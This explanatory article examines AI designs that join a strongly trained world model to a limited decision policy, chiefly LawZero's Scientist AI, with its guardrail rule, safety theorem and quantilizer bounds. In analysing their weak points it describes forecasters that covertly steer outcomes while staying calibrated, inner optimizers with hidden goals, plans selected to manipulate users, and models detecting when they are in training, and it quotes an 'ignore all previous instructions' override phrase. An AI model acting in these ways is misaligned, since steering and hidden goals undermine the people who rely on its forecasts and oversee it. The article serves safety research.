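# AI designs that join a strongly trained world model to a restricted decision policy

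## World models, decision policies and the assumption that they can be kept apart

Some proposals for safer artificial intelligence divide a system into a world model, which predicts what will happen in the world, and a decision policy, which chooses what the system does. Developers train the world model as hard as they can and deliberately keep the decision policy limited. The main examples are Scientist AI, a project of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of designs that require a mathematical guarantee about a system's effects; and the modular planners of Yann LeCun, also a computer scientist. If such designs work, people could use a very knowledgeable AI in fields such as medicine or engineering without building a powerful agent, meaning a system that pursues goals across many situations. All of these designs depend on the separation assumption, which holds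 that the world model can become very strong while the system's choice of actions stays limited.

### A thermostat that forecasts the weather

A thermostat that controls a house's electric radiators and receives the weather forecast could have a world model, an objective and a decision policy. The world model predicts what will happen, including the effects of a given action. Given the forecast, the current temperatures and a heating schedule, it predicts the room temperatures for every hour until morning. The objective is a formula that scores each predicted night, for example by subtracting one point for every degree below 20 °C in any hour and one point for every kilowatt-hour of electricity. The decision policy is the rule that turns predictions into actions. A crude policy would switch the radiators on whenever the model predicts less than 19 °C within the hour. A planner is a more powerful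 policy that runs thousands of schedules through the world model, scores the results and carries out the highest-scoring schedule.

The householder could also remove the decision policy and ask the world model questions directly, such as how likely the pipes are to freeze if the heating stays off all weekend. A world model used this way, to answer questions with probabilities, is a predictor.

Optimizing a world model strongly means reducing its prediction error as far as data and computing power allow. A common measure of error is the log loss, which is −ln *q* if the predictor gave probability *q* to what then happened. Training lowers the average loss. Suppose frost follows a certain kind of evening 30% of the time. A predictor that answers 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an answer of 0.5 and 0.76 for an answer of 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the answer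 equals the true frequency, so stronger training pushes the answer closer to that frequency. When there are too few data to determine the frequency, the ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior (a starting set of probabilities) and the data by Bayes' rule.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) strongly emphasize this property in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They contrast an ordinary classifier with one whose designers give one class double weight, and they argue that only the second has a preference. In the frost example, doubling the loss on frosty nights moves the best answer from 0.30 to 0.46, and adding more data does not move it back.

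Strongly optimizing a plan, unlike strongly optimizing a world model, means searching through more schedules and accepting only the best one. The divided designs call for much optimization in the world model and little in the choice of plans.

### Ways to limit the choice of actions

A restricted decision policy can have a short horizon. The thermostat then scores only the next hour, so its objective doesn't reward overheating the house at noon to keep it warm at midnight. The policy can also have a small set of options, perhaps four schedules that an engineer has tried out. Bengio and colleagues recommend both measures for systems that have to act, because a short horizon makes complex plans harder and a narrow scope reduces the effects any plan can have.

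Designers can also weaken the selection. The thermostat takes the 100 best-scoring schedules out of 10,000 and runs one of them at random. If a schedule has the top score only because of an error in the model, the thermostat now runs it one time in a hundred instead of every time.

Abstention means the system does nothing, or hands the decision back to a person, when its predictions are too uncertain. A veto is a separate check on an action the system has selected. It usually takes the form of a guardrail, which blocks an output or action when its predicted harm passes a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm from releasing an answer with the odds from withholding it, and if it blocks the answer, the system abstains.

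These restrictions depend on the world model to different degrees. A policy limited to four tested schedules can choose only among those four, however bad the world model is. A guardrail that takes its harm estimates from the world model is only as good as those estimates, so the same error can produce a harmful plan and keep the guardrail from blocking it.

### Why limit the choice and not the knowledge

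Suppose the thermostat's world model leaves out the sun shining through the south windows. Its afternoon forecasts will be too cold, but the temperature readings will reveal the error the same day, and retraining will fix it. Now suppose the world model is accurate but the objective is slightly wrong, because it scores the temperature at a sensor in the hallway. A planner that searches hard enough will heat the hallway and leave the bedrooms cold, because that uses the least energy, and the sensor readings will still match the target. Unlike a prediction error, a wrong goal may produce no data that expose it, and the harder the system pursues that goal, the more it sacrifices whatever the goal left out.

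*New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about work by its research fellow Jessica Taylor, describes a starker case, in which a system trades shares for profit and its objective gives no weight to a market crash. Such a flaw may be hard to fix by writing a better objective. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments and theory suggesting that it is hard to specify a goal without a substantial gap between what the designers wrote and what they meant.

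The contrast is less clear than the thermostat example suggests. Data can correct a prediction only where someone collects them, and an error about a rare disaster may be discovered only when the disaster happens. Bengio and colleagues concede a version of this point in their 2026 paper. Their safety result is relative to the Bayesian posterior, and their theorems don't establish whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

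### Oracles, tools and mild optimizers

The idea predates the current designs. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They were concerned with a superintelligent system whose motivation might be flawed, and much of their paper covers ways to control it.

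In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI without motivation. He described an agent as a program that calculates which action would maximize some quantity given a fixed set of data, then executes that action. A "tool" does the same calculation but then gives the user a readable summary, as Google Maps does when it scores possible routes and displays the best one. He argued that as long as programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out, and nothing in the remaining program gives it a reason to deceive. He thought intelligence probably always involves separable steps of this kind, but said he was not highly confident. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term "tool" to a 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

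Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He identified four components whose workings Karnofsky's sketch of a program left unexplained: one to determine what the user wants, a world model, a planner and a function that explains the result. The planner can't check every possible action, so its plan depends on what its search method finds easily as well as on the objective. Explaining the result is harder still. If the planner proposes a DNA sequence whose protein is supposed to cure cancer, people can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. If the designers then require plans that users can understand, the program will be selecting among reports by their effect on a human mind, and a careless objective will favour reports that manipulate the user. The argument shows that a program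 restricted to making suggestions still does plenty of optimization internally, though it doesn't refute the tool idea.

Work on mild optimization instead accepted that the system would act. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that, when told to paint one car pink, does so and stops. Setting a modest target is not enough to produce this behavior. If the objective is 1 for at least one pink car and 0 otherwise, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still has a higher expected score than one with a 0.999 chance, and a maximizer will do whatever it takes to gain the difference. Taylor's proposal, the quantilizer, selects weakly, like the thermostat that draws at random from its best hundred schedules.

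The three current families use these ideas in different proportions. Scientist AI trains a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior and leaves any action to a scaffold, ordinary code that determines when to call the predictor and what to do with its answers. The training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on what a prediction causes in the world.

Guaranteed Safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, combines a mathematical world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model, ideally as a mathematical certificate that a small, trusted program can check.

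LeCun's architecture joins a learned world model to a separate module that scores predicted states, and a planner searches for the action sequence with the best score. The limits on action are built into the scoring module. Engineers write part of this module by hand, and training does not change that part.

### Claim 1: training for prediction creates no preference about outcomes

The separation assumption requires four claims to be true, and evidence for one may have very little bearing on the others. Scientist AI depends most on claim 1. A planner like LeCun's could tolerate claim 1 being false more easily than claim 3, which concerns search.

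Bengio and colleagues (2025) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A predictor can describe a swindler's next move without having any such preference, and it can make errors without one as long as those errors don't favour any particular result. A predictor trained on fixed data alone would count against claim 1 if its errors lined up across many questions so as to make some outcome likelier. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives nearly the same test for intention, which is whether a system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach.

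A preference could enter the world model in at least two ways. The first is imitation. People with goals wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and a model that imitates the text may also imitate the goals. The second is feedback. Suppose the thermostat's maker publishes forecasts of household electricity use, customers adjust their heating in response, and the maker keeps whichever version of the model proved most accurate. That procedure favours self-fulfilling forecasts. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists a related danger, that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer. Consequence-invariant training prevents the feedback problem by design. Whether it also deals with imitation depends on how the designers represent the text.

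### Claim 2: limits on action choice bound the whole system

Limiting a single decision is fairly easy. Claim 2 is that the limit carries over to everything the system brings about, and the Arbital entry explains why it might not. For example, a system might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Building a second system that maximizes without restraint may well meet that threshold, and nothing in the rule excludes it. According to the entry, quantilizers make some progress on this problem because they would not as readily rewrite themselves as maximizers.

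A more ordinary worry is that small steps can add up. A thermostat that may change the temperature by only half a degree at a time can still reach 35 °C by evening. A run would count against claim 2 if every action respected the limit but their total effect went beyond what the limit was meant to prevent. It would be a particularly bad sign if a system with a one-hour horizon reliably took actions that prepared something days ahead, because the long-range planning would then be coming from somewhere other than the decision policy.

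### Claim 3: search does not mainly select the model's errors

A plan's predicted score is its true score plus the model's error, so a search for high predicted scores tends to select plans that the model overrates. If all the plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the plan with the highest predicted score out of 100 will be overrated by 2.5 standard deviations on average. The figure rises to 3.9 for 10,000 plans and 4.9 for a million.

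If the schedules also differ in real quality, with variance *τ*² against an error variance of *σ*², the expected share of error in the winner's apparent advantage is *σ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²). Under these assumptions, search mainly selects errors when the errors vary more than the real differences do. Even then, a wider search brings some real improvement. The dangerous case is a model whose errors grow on unfamiliar plans, because a wide search reaches more of them.

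Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. Researchers can detect it by widening the planner's search and carrying out the highest-scoring plans. If the predicted score keeps rising while the measured result levels off or falls, that counts against claim 3.

### Claim 4: the separation lasts in use

A user can quickly turn a predictor released without goals into part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues described how in 2025. The user repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, has a scaffold carry out the answers, and feeds the new observations back in. They propose guardrails against this, but add that technical measures alone can't remove the risk. Their 2026 argument excludes misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor, so it does not directly support claim 4.

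Karnofsky argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and usually did. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the programs that consult them and overlook the rest. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car applies its own stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because human advice is usually too slow or too expensive. Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to the truth, since people have a reason to remove human approval when the delay and expense outweigh the benefit.

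Evidence against claim 4 would come more from the history of products than from experiments on models. It would be cases where developers began with a separate predictor and later trained it on the results of its own actions, or dropped the veto because customers disliked the delays. If merged systems kept outperforming separated systems of equal cost, that would also be evidence, though less direct, because it would put pressure on developers to merge them.

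## The formal argument for Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

The developers of Scientist AI, who work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, have published a detailed argument for claim 1, that training for prediction creates no preference about outcomes. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the system, list the requirements its training must meet and prove a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The proof is a few lines long. Most of the argument is in the requirements and in two quantities that nobody can compute in practice.

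The system works in three stages. First, software rewrites source text as records of who claimed what. A predictor then learns from these records to estimate the probability that a statement is true. A second trained component, the Explainer, helps by proposing hidden facts that could account for the records. Finally, a scaffold checks each answer with a guardrail and releases or withholds it. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), divides agency into affordances (the means to act), goal-directedness and intelligence. The design limits the first two and lets intelligence grow.

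### Rewriting text as who claimed what

Bengio and colleagues change the training data to keep the predictor from imitating the goals of the people who wrote it. A step they call contextualization turns every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said or wrote certain words at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record of that claim is true because the society did write it, but the predictor has to infer from all the evidence whether the claim itself is true.

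*AI Safety* (2026), a paper that treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider safety architecture, gives a more commercial example, in which a company states that its product is safe. A model that imitates the company's press releases would repeat the statement, while a good predictor would weigh it as evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of such products are safe, and companies call a safe product safe 99% of the time and an unsafe one safe 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the company's statement raises the probability of safety from 0.80 to only 0.81. The same statement from a laboratory that approves 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones would raise it to 0.97.

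Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data are communication acts. The predictor might see almost no factual records about diplomacy, for example, but users will still ask it factual questions about diplomacy. The design therefore requires that whenever a record states that someone claimed *x*, the hidden variables used to explain the record include the statement "*x* is true". Training then adjusts the probability of *x* even if no measurement ever settles whether *x* is true. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become the dominant explanations, because a single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many people wrote about it in many contexts, while a theory about people's habits of speech has to explain each context separately.

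That seems plausible for chemistry. It is less convincing where everyone repeats the same mistake, because "people believe *x*" then explains the records about as well as "*x* is true". A predictor could learn to treat "is true" as "informed people would agree" and still be right almost everywhere that anyone could check. The paper presents the expectation that this won't happen as a premise that needs testing. Researchers could, for example, ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or a claim about it, or check whether answers stay the same when the questions are paraphrased or translated.

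Contextualization might also help against users who try to manipulate the system. An instruction to ignore all previous instructions becomes a record that someone wrote those words, and the predictor hasn't been trained to obey instructions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* therefore suggests that familiar tricks would be much less effective. However, the formal argument doesn't cover adversarial queries, and the paper specifies only what a contextualizing program must do. Nobody has supplied a finished algorithm. The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, which would be the cheapest way to build a predictor, although Bengio and colleagues think experiments that start from one could still provide useful evidence.

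### The predictor and the Explainer

The predictor, *Q*, receives a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its probability that *y* is true given *x*. The target is the Bayesian posterior *P*ₙ, where *n* is the number of records in the dataset. Developers must choose a training loss that is zero when *Q* equals the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. The paper calls such a target honest because it depends only on the prior and the data, not on any benefit from giving a particular answer, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

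Computing the posterior exactly is impossible, because a computer would have to consider every causal model, meaning every program that describes how some variables determine others. The Explainer is meant to make an approximation feasible. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge will close this winter. The Explainer might propose the hidden statement "the bearings have corroded". If the predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.3, and gives closure a probability of 0.8 with corrosion and 0.1 without it, the overall probability of closure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. In practice the system would sample several sets of hidden statements and average the results.

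The Explainer selects the statements to consider, but only the predictor assigns them probabilities. The user can see the statements along with the answer. The predictor can also answer without the Explainer, which is faster but more likely to produce answers that contradict each other.

### Training that ignores consequences

*The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of self-fulfilling forecasts with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict the result. The player can be right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

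Consequence-invariant training removes any reward for such forecasts. The loss, the update rule and the choice among saved versions may not favour or penalize a predictor for the effects of its released answers, whether those effects are actual, predicted or wanted. This excludes reinforcement learning from users' approval and choosing among released versions by their record. The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own forecasts. People can add later observations of a forecast's effects to the dataset for a new training run, but those observations can't affect the current run.

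The boundary between training runs looks like a weak point. A company could obey the rule within every run and still model its next predictor on whichever earlier one made the most money. Bengio and colleagues say that the outcomes of deployment must not influence the selection of future predictors, but that rule is harder to enforce on managers than on training code.

Consequence invariance also has a formal definition, which uses symmetries among possible futures. Let *σ* be a relabelling that swaps some futures for others, leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. For example, *σ* might swap heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*σy* | *σx*) for every such relabelling and every query.

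The Bayesian posterior meets this condition. By definition, *P*ₙ(*σy* | *σx*) is the prior probability of *σy*, *σx* and the data together, divided by the prior probability of *σx* and the data. *σ* leaves the data unchanged because they are in the past, and it preserves the prior, so it changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. The ratio therefore equals *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*).

A real predictor violates the condition as soon as it makes a lopsided error, and a newly initialized one almost certainly violates it. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the symmetry to the training process. A training step from one predictor to another must be exactly as likely as the matching step between their relabelled versions. This prevents training from favouring a predictor that steers towards one future over a twin that steers towards its mirror image, but the symmetry alone doesn't prevent training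 from producing one of the two. The paper also acknowledges that the requirement is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule needs more work.

### A forecaster that could steer a random walk

The paper uses a random walk to show what a fully invariant predictor could and couldn't do. A marker starts at zero on a line of whole numbers and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that the marker will move right. The marker then moves right with that probability, except that any forecast below 1/4 has the effect of 1/4 and any forecast above 3/4 has the effect of 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-fulfilling.

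A forecaster could publish 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and the marker would soon hover around +5. Checking the forecaster's accuracy would not reveal this steering. If developers selected forecasters by their accuracy after release, they would favor steering, because a self-fulfilling forecast of 3/4 has an average log loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 1/2.

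Invariance excludes this forecaster. Exchange left and right by flipping the random bits that drive the marker and replacing every published forecast *q* with 1 − *q*. If the prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely, this exchange preserves it. An invariant predictor must then give a step to the right from position *z* the same probability as a step to the left from −*z*. Let *b*(*z*) be the forecast for a step to the right minus 1/2, which measures the push to the right. The condition becomes

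*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), and so *b*(0) = 0.

The forecaster that steers towards +5 has a push of +1/4 at both 3 and −3, but the condition requires the push at −3 to be −1/4. It also has a push of +1/4 at zero, where there should be none.

Bengio and colleagues state two limitations. The symmetry doesn't protect against steering towards a target that the symmetry leaves in place, so a predictor may steer the marker back to zero from both sides. How strong the protection is also depends on how many symmetries map the unwanted event to separate events that the system's query language can express. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

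The first limitation may matter more than the case of a target at zero suggests. A predictor that pushes the marker outwards, to the right from positive positions and to the left from negative ones, also satisfies the condition. Suppose harm occurs when the marker is 100 steps from zero in either direction. This takes 10,000 steps on average with forecasts of 1/2, but only about 200 with the strongest outward push. Many real harms are more like leaving a safe region than reaching a particular destination. A power grid can fail in many ways, and a symmetry that exchanges one kind of failure for another does not protect against failure in general.

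### The guardrail rule

A predictor with no preferences would estimate whether a poison recipe works as readily as it would forecast rain. The scaffold therefore has to hold back some answers. Designers first define a harmful event *H*. For each candidate answer, the predictor estimates the probability of *H* if the scaffold releases the answer and the probability if it releases nothing. The scaffold converts both into log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and computes

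Δ = log-odds of *H* with the answer − log-odds of *H* without it.

It counts a negative difference as zero. If Δ is at least *α*, a threshold that the designers set, the scaffold withholds the answer and returns the symbol "noprediction".

In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives this a probability of 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing that figure will cause a harmful event. If the chance without an answer were 1%, Δ would be 3.7. The scaffold returns "noprediction".

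Because the rule uses log-odds, it is stricter about rare harms than common ones. With *α* = 0.5, it blocks an answer that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to two in a million (Δ = 0.69), but releases an answer that raises the chance of a harm from 30% to 40% (Δ = 0.44). The strictness makes sense for catastrophes, but for harms that are already likely, designers would probably also want to limit the absolute increase.

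The rule also depends on silence being the cautious choice. That is reasonable when someone asks about toxins, but not when a surgeon needs to know immediately whether two drugs interact. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis.

Claim 2 concerned small steps that add up, and the same problem arises here. An answer with a Δ of 0.1 is well below a threshold of 0.5. But if the increases simply added up, a hundred such answers would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. The safety argument therefore needs a further condition, that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total increase over the whole deployment below a second threshold, A_safe. The rule for single answers doesn't imply this, and somebody has to check it or assume it for each deployment. For a deployment of limited length, the paper suggests dividing a fixed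 risk budget among the answers. (A 2024 bound on harm from Bengio's group concerns the risk estimate for a single action.)

### The safety theorem

A predictor is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than A_safe, compared with a system that always abstains. This increase is measured under the Bayesian posterior, so a predictor doesn't count as dangerous for missing a hazard that the posterior also misses.

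The initial weights and the order of the training data are random, so after any number of steps there is a probability distribution over the predictors that training might have produced. Bengio and colleagues group predictors with nearly the same training loss into loss bands and define two quantities.

Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialized predictors in each loss band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions.

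The theorem assumes that, at every step of training, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times its value at initialization. It also assumes that training cannot reach any set of predictors that had zero probability at initialization.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof splits the probability of a dangerous predictor by loss band. This probability is the sum, over all bands, of the probability that the predictor is in the band times the dangerous fraction of that band at that step. By the premise, each dangerous fraction is at most C_bad times its initial value, and the initial value is at most R_shell, so each dangerous fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell. Because the band probabilities add up to 1, the probability of a dangerous predictor is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

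Training can shift all the probability into the bands with the lowest loss without weakening the bound. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, can therefore say that accuracy and safety involve no trade-off. It also describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but the theorem doesn't give a number for that chance. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were instead a billion, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

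The theorem follows from the premise about C_bad by simple algebra, and that premise comes close to assuming the conclusion. As literally stated, the premise requires only that C_bad be finite. With finitely many loss bands, some finite value always works, because no fraction can exceed 1. The strength of the result therefore depends on how small C_bad and R_shell are.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. An appendix works out an idealized version, in which a predictor's deviation from the posterior points in a random direction in a space of *d* dimensions, *m* of which matter for the harm. On average, these harmful dimensions account for *m*/*d* of the squared deviation, or 1% if *d* = 10,000 and *m* = 100. If a predictor were dangerous only when this share reached 10%, the appendix's formula would put the dangerous fraction below 10⁻³¹³. If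 the threshold were 2%, the fraction would be about three in a billion. Even in this favourable case, the bound changes by some 300 orders of magnitude depending on the threshold, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous predictors may no longer be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalizes.

The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariant training. Since nothing in the training signal refers to harm, training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if danger correlated with something the optimizer responds to, such as the size of a gradient. The paper proposes testing this by taking predictors with matching losses and checking whether such features can be used to identify which of them belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set.

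Neither factor can be computed in practice. Random initialization will almost never yield an accurate predictor, so researchers can't collect a sample of accurate untrained predictors and count the dangerous ones. They can search the narrow loss bands where training ends up. Finding many dangerous predictors there would cast serious doubt on a claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would not establish the claim.

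Readers who reject the premise about C_bad can rely instead on a limit result in another appendix. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the posterior. The result doesn't cover what might happen before training reaches the limit.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

The paper illustrates the scale with a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail is a Scientist AI predictor. The harmful event is severe mental harm to a large number of initially healthy users. Suppose this requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

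Now suppose that one predictor in 10,000 has a single flaw that produces all the errors. Such a predictor might classify as supportive any warm message that draws a user away from friends and family. The fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is then at least 0.0001, however rare the combination would be if the errors were independent. If C_bad were 100, the theorem would allow a 1% chance of a dangerous predictor.

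This doesn't refute the theorem. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, and they define R_shell as the actual fraction, shared causes included. But the example suggests a size for R_shell that would be justified only if errors were independent. Shared errors are to be expected because one network answers all the questions. The design makes them more likely by requiring predictions about the future to reuse causal mechanisms learned from the past. This reuse helps the predictor handle new situations, but it would also carry a mistake into all of them.

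The paper considers errors of meaning that many answers share, and argues that they would usually conflict with the constraints that training imposes on paraphrases, implications and contradictions, and that nothing in training favors them. This is a good answer for errors that make the system contradict itself, but a predictor could misjudge warm, isolating messages in the same way under every paraphrase without contradicting itself. That error would show up only in a comparison with the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly.

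### Hidden goals, unspoken knowledge and undecided causes

Training might produce an inner optimizer, a network that internally pursues a goal absent from the training loss. Bengio and colleagues reply that if training reached the exact minimum of the loss, the predictor would equal the posterior and have no separate goal. If training stops short of that minimum, an inner optimizer could do serious harm only by making many coordinated errors on the guardrail's questions, and they argue that such predictors are rare. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

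The reply about the exact minimum is sound, but no real training run reaches that minimum. The reply about rarity depends on C_bad being small, which is less certain for an inner optimizer than for random errors. A network that can search for good moves or strategies may well find it easier to predict a chess player or a company. Training could then favour internal search because it improves accuracy, even without any reward for consequences. Such a search may remain just a tool for predicting others, but the theorem can't show that it will, because it assumes the limit on C_bad.

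A related objection is that the system may contain knowledge that its outputs don't reflect. The predictor's inner layers could encode that a recipe is dangerous while its output gives a low probability of harm. Getting a model to report such knowledge is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer partly addresses it, because its hidden statements have to contribute to the prediction. If it produced a pleasant rationale that didn't support the answer, the probabilities would be inconsistent and the loss would rise. This works only for knowledge that the system can put into words, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not fully solved. They argue that the safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because unspoken knowledge becomes dangerous only through coordinated guardrail errors. This defence therefore also depends on C_bad and R_shell.

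Observation alone can't settle some questions about causes. Suppose patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may give it mainly to the sickest patients, and more records of the same kind may never separate the two explanations. This matters for the guardrail because estimating what an answer would bring about requires causal knowledge. Bengio and colleagues require data that eventually reveal everything observable variables can reveal about the true causal model, which a finite dataset may not do. They also note that some causal models remain indistinguishable in their framework. The dataset may include experiments that other people have run, which helps with drugs but less with the effects of releasing answers from a new kind of AI. For those effects, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding the results of small artificial cases in which predictions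 influence outcomes. When the data don't settle a cause, an honest predictor should report its uncertainty and the guardrail should often abstain. Abstaining is safer than guessing but makes the system less useful, and if the prior strongly favours the wrong explanation, the predictor may not be uncertain at all.

### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025. It started with US$30 million, and a Gates Foundation grant for new benchmarks and algorithms brought the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was increasingly confident of a technical solution within "a reasonable number of years".

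LawZero secured much larger resources after the July 2026 paper. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the organization (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), an article in the Canadian technology publication BetaKit, adds that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

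The published work is mainly theory and design. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues and one experimental study. The experiment used existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers masked part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Since some training methods use masking, the researchers discuss whether a model could detect that it is in training. That possibility matters for any argument that infers a system's behaviour in use from its behaviour in training, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

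No results from a trained Scientist AI prototype were publicly known by late 2026. The NVIDIA donation suggests that LawZero was building parts of the system, or about to. Public evidence doesn't yet show whether contextualization works on a large body of text, or whether a predictor trained this way can compete with an ordinary language model.

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI to speed up research and as a guardrail that monitors other companies' AI agents and blocks harmful actions. As a guardrail, the predictor would encounter text and actions from capable systems that might be trying to deceive it, and the theorem does not cover this adversarial setting. LawZero is also researching agentic extensions, which are in strong demand, but no similar theorem covers them.

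## Bounds on limited action choice built on a strong predictor, and tests of them

Once a scaffold turns a predictor's answers into actions, safety depends on claim 2, that limits on action choice bound the whole system. Researchers have proved bounds for several such limits, but each bound is relative to a baseline, such as the actions a person would probably take. If the model is very strong, the comparison with that baseline can be much less reassuring, even though the proof still holds.

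### Quantilizers

Taylor presented the quantilizer at a workshop in 2016. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives every available action a probability, for example the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction *q* of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ.

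An action that survives the cut has probability γ(*a*)/*q*, and every other action has probability zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under γ. Multiplying by any cost that is never negative, and adding over all actions, gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of γ.

Designers don't need to know the cost function, so the bound covers harms they forgot to write into the objective. MIRI reports that Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee does better. A policy that made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely would break the bound for a cost attached to that action alone.

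Suppose one action in a million under γ causes a catastrophe. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is at most 0.0001. The chance is that high only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%, which could happen if, for example, seizing other people's resources raises the score.

A smaller *q* gives better plans but a weaker bound. If only one human plan in a million would solve the problem, *q* has to be about one in a million, and the bound on the probability of catastrophe is then 1. The bound is also useless where ordinary actions are risky. If a common operation kills 1% of patients, the bound for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is again 1.

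### Asking the model for plans that succeed

The rate of one in a million was for human behavior. Developers with a strong world model have a reason to use a different base distribution, because they can ask the model for plans that succeed. Suppose one human plan in a thousand succeeds at some ambitious task, and all the catastrophic plans are among the successes. If the new base distribution contains only the successful plans, catastrophic plans make up 0.001 of it, and the quantilizer's bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.1.

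The bound is still correct, but asking for success already selected the best thousandth of human plans, and the factor 1/*q* doesn't include that selection. Measured against human plans, the whole system has a *q* of 0.00001. A weak model would do less damage, since many of its "successful" plans would be ordinary plans that end with a confident claim of success, while a strong model would supply plans that work. The decision policy is as limited as before, but much of the search now happens inside the predictor.

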